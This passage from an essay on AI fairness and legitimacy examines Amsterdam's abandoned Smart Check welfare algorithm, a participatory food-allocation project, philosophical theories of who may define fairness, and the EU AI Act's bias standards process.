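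The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not tested for. The correction itself had widened the gap between parents and others on the test data. In the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because more than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction.

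Open Research Amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method, false positives fell and the bias test was inconclusive. It includes no figures, so the journalists' published data are better evidence, though the journalists also relied on totals that the city calculated for them.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said an algorithm with so much bias would have been very difficult to justify. The project manager had wanted another year to improve it. The elected city council had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and in April 2024 it agreed to end the project.

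### Being consulted and deciding

The Participation Council got what it wanted 20 months after asking for it, but the reason was the pilot's results. The city now lists Smart Check among its examples of citizen participation. Lee and colleagues would call this mediated participation, in which designers listen to people and keep control of the design. In their own project, which they call direct participation, stakeholders' models and votes went straight into the algorithm.

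| Decision | Pittsburgh | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to develop a system | Charity | City |
| Which facts it may use | Researchers, drawing on earlier interviews | City, which dropped some after the council objected |
| What counts as fair | Participants' models | City |
| How much each group's view counts | Participants | City |
| Whether to put it into use | Charity | City |

The two kinds of participation differ in what happens when the organisers dislike an answer. If the Pittsburgh participants had all cared only about distance, their algorithm would have recommended the nearest organisation, however unevenly that spread the food. Nobody had to follow the Amsterdam council's advice. Neither account of Smart Check describes the city inviting the council to choose between definitions of fairness, although the city's presentation covered the analysis of bias.

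But the Pittsburgh participants had no more say than the council over whether the organisation used the system. They could decide how to weigh the eight factors, and the charity could still choose not to use the finished algorithm.

### Whether "do not build it" is an answer

An official could object that the city needed to know how to flag applications fairly, and the Participation Council replied instead that the city should not flag them this way at all. Some of the council's reasons do concern values other than fairness. Someone could accept the city's definition of fairness and still reject Smart Check because they valued privacy more than catching errors.

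The complaint about proportion, however, can be read as a claim about what fair treatment requires. The city's definition only compares groups, so a model that wrongly flagged 40% of every group would satisfy it. The council also objected to examining everybody's data to find a few irregularities. By that standard, every version of Smart Check could fail, however evenly its mistakes were spread across groups. "Do not build it" would then follow from a rival definition of fairness. The food bank's stakeholders reason the same way when they reject any policy that serves the volunteers' friends first.

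A designer can find out whether a refusal expresses a grounding by asking the objectors what would change their minds. If they would accept a model that investigated far fewer people, they have a standard that the designer can try to meet. If nothing would persuade them, they are probably rejecting the system's purpose or the designer's right to pursue it. The project manager believed the whole council would never have supported Smart Check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city to stop, objected at least partly to the system's purpose. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

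Some ways of asking people don't allow them to refuse. The Pittsburgh program asked which of two organisations should get a donation, and a model built from the answers can't represent "neither". This did little harm there, because the food had to go somewhere. But suppose Amsterdam had asked the council's members which of two applicants it should investigate. Models built from their answers could have voted on every application, and the city could have presented the result as a system designed by welfare recipients. *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. Here it would have been the only honest form open to a member who thought neither applicant should be investigated.

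Refusal has consequences too, as leaving the meal vouchers unused would. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always called the old process discriminatory. The city could have asked the council to compare the model, the caseworkers and a plan for fewer investigations, and shown it the known errors of each.

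### Who takes part

The people in Pittsburgh who ate the food had no models or votes, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. The participants had answered an email from the charity. All but one were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700.

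Such stand-ins can be wrong. The charity's staff had assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives. One employee concluded she had probably been hearing mainly from those who complained. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when they could earn a reward for a realistic estimate.

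Amsterdam did ask benefit recipients, but its model screened new applicants, who might have had different concerns. The city also controlled whether the Participation Council existed, and it was gone by 2024. Rules published in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2025), the Dutch official gazette, cover what appears to be its successor. The city executive appoints the members, normally from candidates proposed by a committee on which it fills half the seats. Nobody whose term on the old council has ended may join. That rule may only limit how long people serve, but it excludes those who have experience opposing Smart Check.

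At the food bank, giving the households a vote could change the policy. If only the volunteers, the council and the charity each have one vote under the Borda rule, equal parcels win with 4 points, ahead of parcels by household size with 3 and priority for the poorest with 2. If the households also get one vote and rank household size first, priority for the poorest second and equal parcels last, parcels by household size win by 5 points to 4. But if a volunteer filled in the households' ranking for them and put equal parcels first, equal parcels would win again.

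## Who has the right to fix the meaning

If a volunteer filled in the households' ballot for them and guessed their ranking correctly, the households could still object that nobody had asked them. People can make the same complaint about any grounding, however good it is. A grounding is legitimate if the people who disagree with it still have a reason to accept it. Philosophers disagree about what that reason could be, and their answers favour different ways of settling a dispute.

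### The argument from power

In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who use AI to govern others must justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and why they are the ones who have it. A good rule for dividing parcels would justify only what the power is for. Applied to groundings, the argument might run as follows:

1. When groundings conflict, whoever fixes the system's grounding largely determines what the system does.
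2. What the system does affects other people's important interests.
3. Those people can't avoid the effects at a reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who determines such things for people who can't avoid them has power over those people.
5. Power over people of equal standing needs a justification that they could accept.
6. So whoever fixes the grounding owes the people affected a justification that they could accept.

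The argument applies only to real conflicts. The volunteers and the council rank the three parcel policies in the same order, so if the food bank acts on rankings alone, choosing between their groundings gives nobody any power. Where groundings do conflict, it may be hard to tell who has the power. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* notes that AI guidelines often describe values vaguely, which leaves developers to interpret them and can produce inconsistent results. A developer may regard this interpretation as a technical job.

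How much an organization should explain its definitions also depends on the stakes. A music service owes its listeners little explanation of how it decides which songs count as "relaxing", but a food bank owes hungry families a good deal of explanation for the definitions it uses.

Companies can dispute the claim that people can't avoid the effects, because nobody has to use a private product. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes leaving and complaining as the two ways customers keep a firm's behavior in check. Someone choosing between chatbots may find it easy to leave, and the company then owes less justification for its definition. But the person affected is often not the customer. An employer chooses the software that screens job applicants, and the applicants can't switch to another product. Leaving also does little good if every rival uses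 the same definition, or if the harm comes from other people's use. A voter who gives up a slanted chatbot still lives under the government that its other users help to elect. Whether the people affected have a better alternative therefore matters more than whether the product is private, and the food bank's households have no such alternative.

Donors gave the food for the town's use and the council pays the rent, so the volunteers don't have the same freedom to choose who gets it as a neighbour giving away spare tomatoes. The food bank has also told everyone that it will be fair, and an organisation that promises fairness gives people a reason to ask what it means by the word.

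The most disputed step is the demand for a justification people could accept. In *Against Public Reason* (2015), David Enoch argues that people who act on a moral belief rely on its being true, not on its being theirs, so they aren't necessarily treating anyone else as inferior. On this view, if need really is what matters, the charity can act on it without the volunteers' agreement. One reply is that the volunteers can make the same argument for sameness. Since the food bank has only one program, both sides need a way to decide that doesn't assume one of them is right.

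"Could accept" is also vague. If it means that everybody affected must actually agree, one stubborn person can block any rule. If it means that ideally reasonable people would agree, a designer can imagine them agreeing to almost anything.

### What might make a grounding legitimate

In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke based political authority on consent, which he thought people could give tacitly, even by travelling on a country's roads. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about staying. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule just by not jumping into the sea. A household that signs the food bank's rules in order to eat is in much the same position. The charity's consent carries more weight because it can refuse,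 but what it agrees to still depends on whether a church has offered it a hall.

Another standard gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can tell who will be affected until they know what the decision is, so the safest course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For the food bank, that would cover the households, the donors, people who stay away because the present rules embarrass them, and perhaps the food bank in the next town. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake. This keeps the list manageable by giving very little say to people with very little at stake, but someone has to measure the stakes.

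Other philosophers start from disagreement among careful, well-meaning people. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls attributes this disagreement to complex evidence, vague concepts and different experiences of life. He concludes that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Jeremy Waldron replies in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about religion, so they may not agree even on those essentials. He argues that they still need a common decision, and that a majority vote respects them by giving each person's view the same weight.

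A majority vote among the food bank's three stakeholders would choose equal parcels. Waldron's argument gives the charity a reason to accept this result, but a weaker one if the same two parties outvote the charity every time. The argument gives the households no reason to accept it, because they had no vote.

American health insurance raises a similar problem, because people disagree about which patients should come first. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed four conditions for a fair process. Insurers should publish their reasons, rely on considerations that fair-minded people accept as relevant, let patients appeal and have decisions revised, and have someone ensure they do all this. The food bank could meet these conditions without agreeing on what fairness is, but several different rules could meet them too, so it would still have to choose between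 those rules.

A grounding might instead be legitimate because it works. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone has authority over you if following their directions would help you act on the reasons you already have better than using your own judgement would. A dietitian can have this kind of authority at the food bank, because all three stakeholders want nourishing parcels and the dietitian knows better than they do what a family of six needs for a week. But a dietitian has no special knowledge of whether need matters more than sameness, and David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not by itself entitle anyone to rule. Expertise is therefore a good basis for deciding how to measure something once people have agreed on what to measure.

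In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that someone with unchecked power over you dominates you even if they use it kindly. His remedy is to make decisions contestable, which requires public reasons, a way for people to object, and a forum that will hear their objections and can change the decision. At the food bank, a household of five that received a parcel for four should be able to get the mistake corrected. It should also be able to challenge the rule itself, which many complaints procedures don't allow.

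People who want to contest a decision need to see what the system does. Razeghi shows that auditing a language model on a fixed collection of texts can miss failures that appear only in its own responses to users. Someone who has only the written rule and a few test results may therefore lack the evidence needed to contest the decision.

### Principles that people could endorse

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists working on AI should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to identify the true moral principles. Agreement on a word such as "fairness" isn't enough, because people may accept the word but interpret it differently. Gabriel considers three sources of better agreement: human rights that most societies already recognise, principles people would choose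 without knowing their own position in society, and voting or other methods of social choice.

At the food bank, a human right to food would rule out turning a starving family away but wouldn't settle how big each parcel should be. Asking people to choose a principle without knowing their own position gives more guidance. This is a version of Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). In five studies, 2,508 participants chose how an AI assistant should help a group gather resources. Those who didn't know whether they would be well or badly placed more often told it to help the worst-off. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, when they had a selfish reason to change it.

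That lends some support to the charity. But the researchers decided which principles people could choose from and what counted as worst off. A volunteer could accept the result and still say that the poorest household at the counter is not always the worst off, because a large family behind it may have less food per person.

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply the demand for justification to whole AI systems. They criticise the popular aims of making AI follow its users' intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both aims give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither can be justified to people who hold different values. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from a process that treats the claims of everyone affected fairly. On this view, a chatbot that does exactly what its user wants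 can still be misaligned because of how it treats somebody else.

The proposal is open to an old objection to public justification. Public justification requires that power be justifiable to every reasonable person subject to it. In *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002), Steven Wall points out that some reasonable people reject this requirement, so it seems to fail its own test. Estlund had already suggested an answer in *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998), that the requirement is simply true, whether or not everyone accepts it. The drawback is that at least one moral claim then has authority over people who deny it.

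A company that announces a fair process still chooses whom to invite, what to ask and whether to act on the answer, as Amsterdam did when it consulted its Participation Council. Gabriel and Keeling explain why companies that write specifications for their own models owe the public a justification. Their account is less helpful for choosing among several defensible processes.

### How the ways of settling it compare

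Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call merging values a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimisation problem. The same is true of the other ways of settling a conflict, because each begins with a choice that somebody has to make.

| Way of settling it | Who makes the choice behind it | Best claim to legitimacy | What a loser can object |
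|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning varies with context | Whoever draws the boundaries | Local people decide local matters | "My neighbours' meaning isn't mine." |
| Merging by formula | Whoever sets p, influence and tie-breaks | One rule for everybody's scores | "Another p would have given another winner." |
| A grounding for each group | Whoever divides the shared resources | Members accept their own group's meaning | "Our group got too little to share out." |
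| Arguing | Whoever sets the agenda and the time | People hear reasons | "I couldn't come, or they didn't listen." |
| Bargaining | Whoever can afford to walk away | Every party agrees | "I agreed because I had no alternative." |
| Designer fiat | The designer | Someone is answerable | "I can't see the rule or change it." |
| Asking the people affected | Whoever writes the questions | The people affected have a say | "You didn't let us say no." |

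Anyone who knows the food bank's scores can decide the winner by choosing p, even though the formula looks impartial because it treats all scores alike. The stakeholders would have more reason to accept the result if they had fixed p, how much influence each of them had, and the tie-breaking rule before anyone reported a score.

Settling a definition through discussion favours some people over others. Lynn Sanders observes in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some people are better at presenting their views in the accepted manner, and that listeners take some people more seriously whatever they say. Attendance can also be unequal. If the food bank discussed fairness at six evening meetings, the council's officer would attend as part of the job, while a parent on night shifts would lose six nights' wages. Paying people to attend and holding some meetings at the counter would help, but wouldn't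 make anyone better at presenting their views.

Bargaining works well when the aim is consent, but it does badly at giving the parties equal standing, since the charity's influence grew when it was offered a building. A definition set by local context can serve local people in general and still fail a local minority, as the margin of appreciation would have failed Dudgeon without court review. Letting the designer decide alone does worst on consent and on giving people a say, and people can contest the decision only if the designer publishes the rule and someone else can overturn it.

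These standards can also conflict. The charity would rather the food bank closed than accept equal parcels, so requiring unanimous consent would rule out what the majority wants. Giving the households a say might produce a third kind of parcel, and a dietitian might object to all three.

Consent and contestability conflict as well. If the stakeholders sign a five-year agreement, they can plan around it, but a family that moves to the town in the second year can't reopen it. If anyone can reopen the agreement at any time, nobody can rely on it, and people with the patience to keep objecting will gain influence.

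Any of the seven methods can include a right to contest, which is the easiest protection to add against a grounding that turns out badly. It is not enough by itself, because it leaves the work of objecting to the people who lost, who may already have the least time and money. A successful appeal also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a family going without food.

### The European AI standards

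A legislature can name a value and leave others to define it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to examine their data for bias and take steps against it. The Act sets no method for measuring bias and no limit on how much is acceptable. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that it leaves such questions to standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

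CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, draft the standards through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. When the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the AI Act. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually the easiest.

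Who sits on JTC 21 is hard to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who had mentioned online that they took part:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
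| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55%. The European Commission told the group in January 2025 that industry was still the majority. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. It cited a questionnaire the committee had circulated in March 2025.

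The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If all 24 consultants in the campaigners' list called themselves independent, 62% of the people on it would fall outside industry. Outsiders can't check this, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and its list of members doesn't show their employers. The campaigners' list may also be unrepresentative, because it relies on people who advertise their committee work online.

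Besides the numbers, critics object to undisclosed interests and to standards that may not prevent harm. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every step a standard requires and still harm people. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, accepted that standards tend to prescribe processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

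The Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical ones requires industry expertise, and that companies are the standards' main users. The campaigners want rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission says that such rules would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

It also points to protections for everyone else. Small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions are each represented by an EU-funded organisation that follows the committee's work. The one for small firms leads the working group on risk management, and the one for trade unions leads a task group on inclusiveness. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. Seven Commission officials observe the committee, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of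 the law. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

These are real checks, and the Commission has used its power of review to protect the Act's meaning of "risk". It rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, partly because the standard used the word differently. International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that used the international meaning could have managed the risks to itself carefully and overlooked those to the public.

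Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should avoid interpreting the law's requirements and be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard for cable strength could probably do both, but this is harder for bias. A standard that requires a company to equalise false positive rates interprets what the law means by bias, while one that lets the company choose among several tests leaves room for arbitrary choices. Davis and Schmidt see a related dilemma about legitimacy. The committee can settle contested questions itself, arguably without the authority to do so, or seek a consensus among people with opposed interests, which may be impossible. They add that critics have found it easier to fault the arrangement than to find an alternative.

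In the most recent official verdict, dated 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and accepted that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the procedures more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). EU courts have held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. In a letter of April 2026, however, the Ombudsman observed that the court had not decided whether that interest extends to minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

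Delays have narrowed participation. The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The European trade unions' *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reported that a draft could also skip the final formal vote if it did well in the public enquiry. These changes made people who had already found it hard to join the committee even less likely to influence those drafts.

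By late 2026, one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates it to 14 October. It covers how a provider organises its work, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. The rest were still in development in October, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Partly because of the missing standards, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

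The standard that matters most for fairness, prEN 18283 on managing bias, was still a draft in November 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft, says the standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The draft covers other bias too, but for this kind, the power to fix the meaning has passed from the legislature to a committee and then to the company that builds the system, which is close to designer fiat.

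The Commission proposed wider reforms in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the reforms would set clearer deadlines, make it easier for smaller firms to take part, and clarify when the Commission may issue its own specifications. If the Commission issued one for bias, an accountable public body would be choosing the definition, but it would have less of the technical knowledge that was the reason for delegating.

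The European system's strongest claim to legitimacy is expertise, backed by public review. Its weakest point is that few parties can formally contest a standard. An applicant who thinks a hiring system is biased may be able to sue under discrimination law, but only the European Parliament and national governments can start a formal objection to the standard that the hiring system met.

### Who decides how to decide

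Every proposal for a fair process uses the disputed word. Suppose the food bank lets its households vote. It serves 51 people who live alone, 29 families of four, and 20 couples who are the poorest of all, and each group votes for the policy that suits it best:

| How the food bank gives out votes | Equal parcels | Parcels by household size | Priority for the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each household | **51** | 29 | 20 |
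| One for each person | 51 | **116** | 40 |
| Five for each of the poorest households, one for each of the others | 51 | 29 | **100** |

Each way of giving out votes produces a majority for the matching way of giving out food. Someone who thinks fairness means equal shares for every household will find the first row fair, and someone who thinks it depends on need can cite Brighouse and Fleurbaey in support of the last row. The households could vote on how to give out votes, but they would first have to settle how many votes each household gets in that decision.

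If stakeholders score each merging formula by the policy it leads to, the median, the mean and the midpoint each select themselves, so self-selection doesn't help in deciding among the three. A stricter test is whether a rule selects itself whatever people want and whatever the alternative rules are. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that a rule that passes this test, treats the options alike and respects unanimous wishes must let one person decide everything.

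Another proposal is to rely only on what everyone already accepts. All three stakeholders would reject a vote that the volunteers counted in secret, just as they reject serving the volunteers' friends first. Several procedures would remain. If they all led to the same policy, nobody would have to choose between them, but at the food bank they lead to different policies. In other disputes this is worth checking early, because it takes little effort and could end the argument.

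Rawls described a different kind of justification, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Neither has to come first, so there is no need for an initial procedure that everything else rests on. If a household vote left large families hungry, that would count against giving each household one vote, but a good reason for that voting method would also count in favour of the result. However, the volunteers and the charity could each reach a different equilibrium.

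The legal scholar Frank Michelman found the same regress in constitutions, since a democratic process depends on laws that would have to come from a democratic process. Jürgen Habermas replied in *Constitutional Democracy* (2001) that no founding can be fully democratic by its own standards, but later generations can use the procedures they inherit to correct those procedures, including by admitting people the founders left out.

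This seems the most useful answer for the food bank, although it works only if the inherited procedure can be changed. The stakeholders could start with a method none of them considers ideal, choose it before they know which policy it would favour, and let it lapse after a year. If the households get a vote under the first method, they can use it to change how votes are given out under the next; otherwise they have to rely on the people who left them out to make that change.
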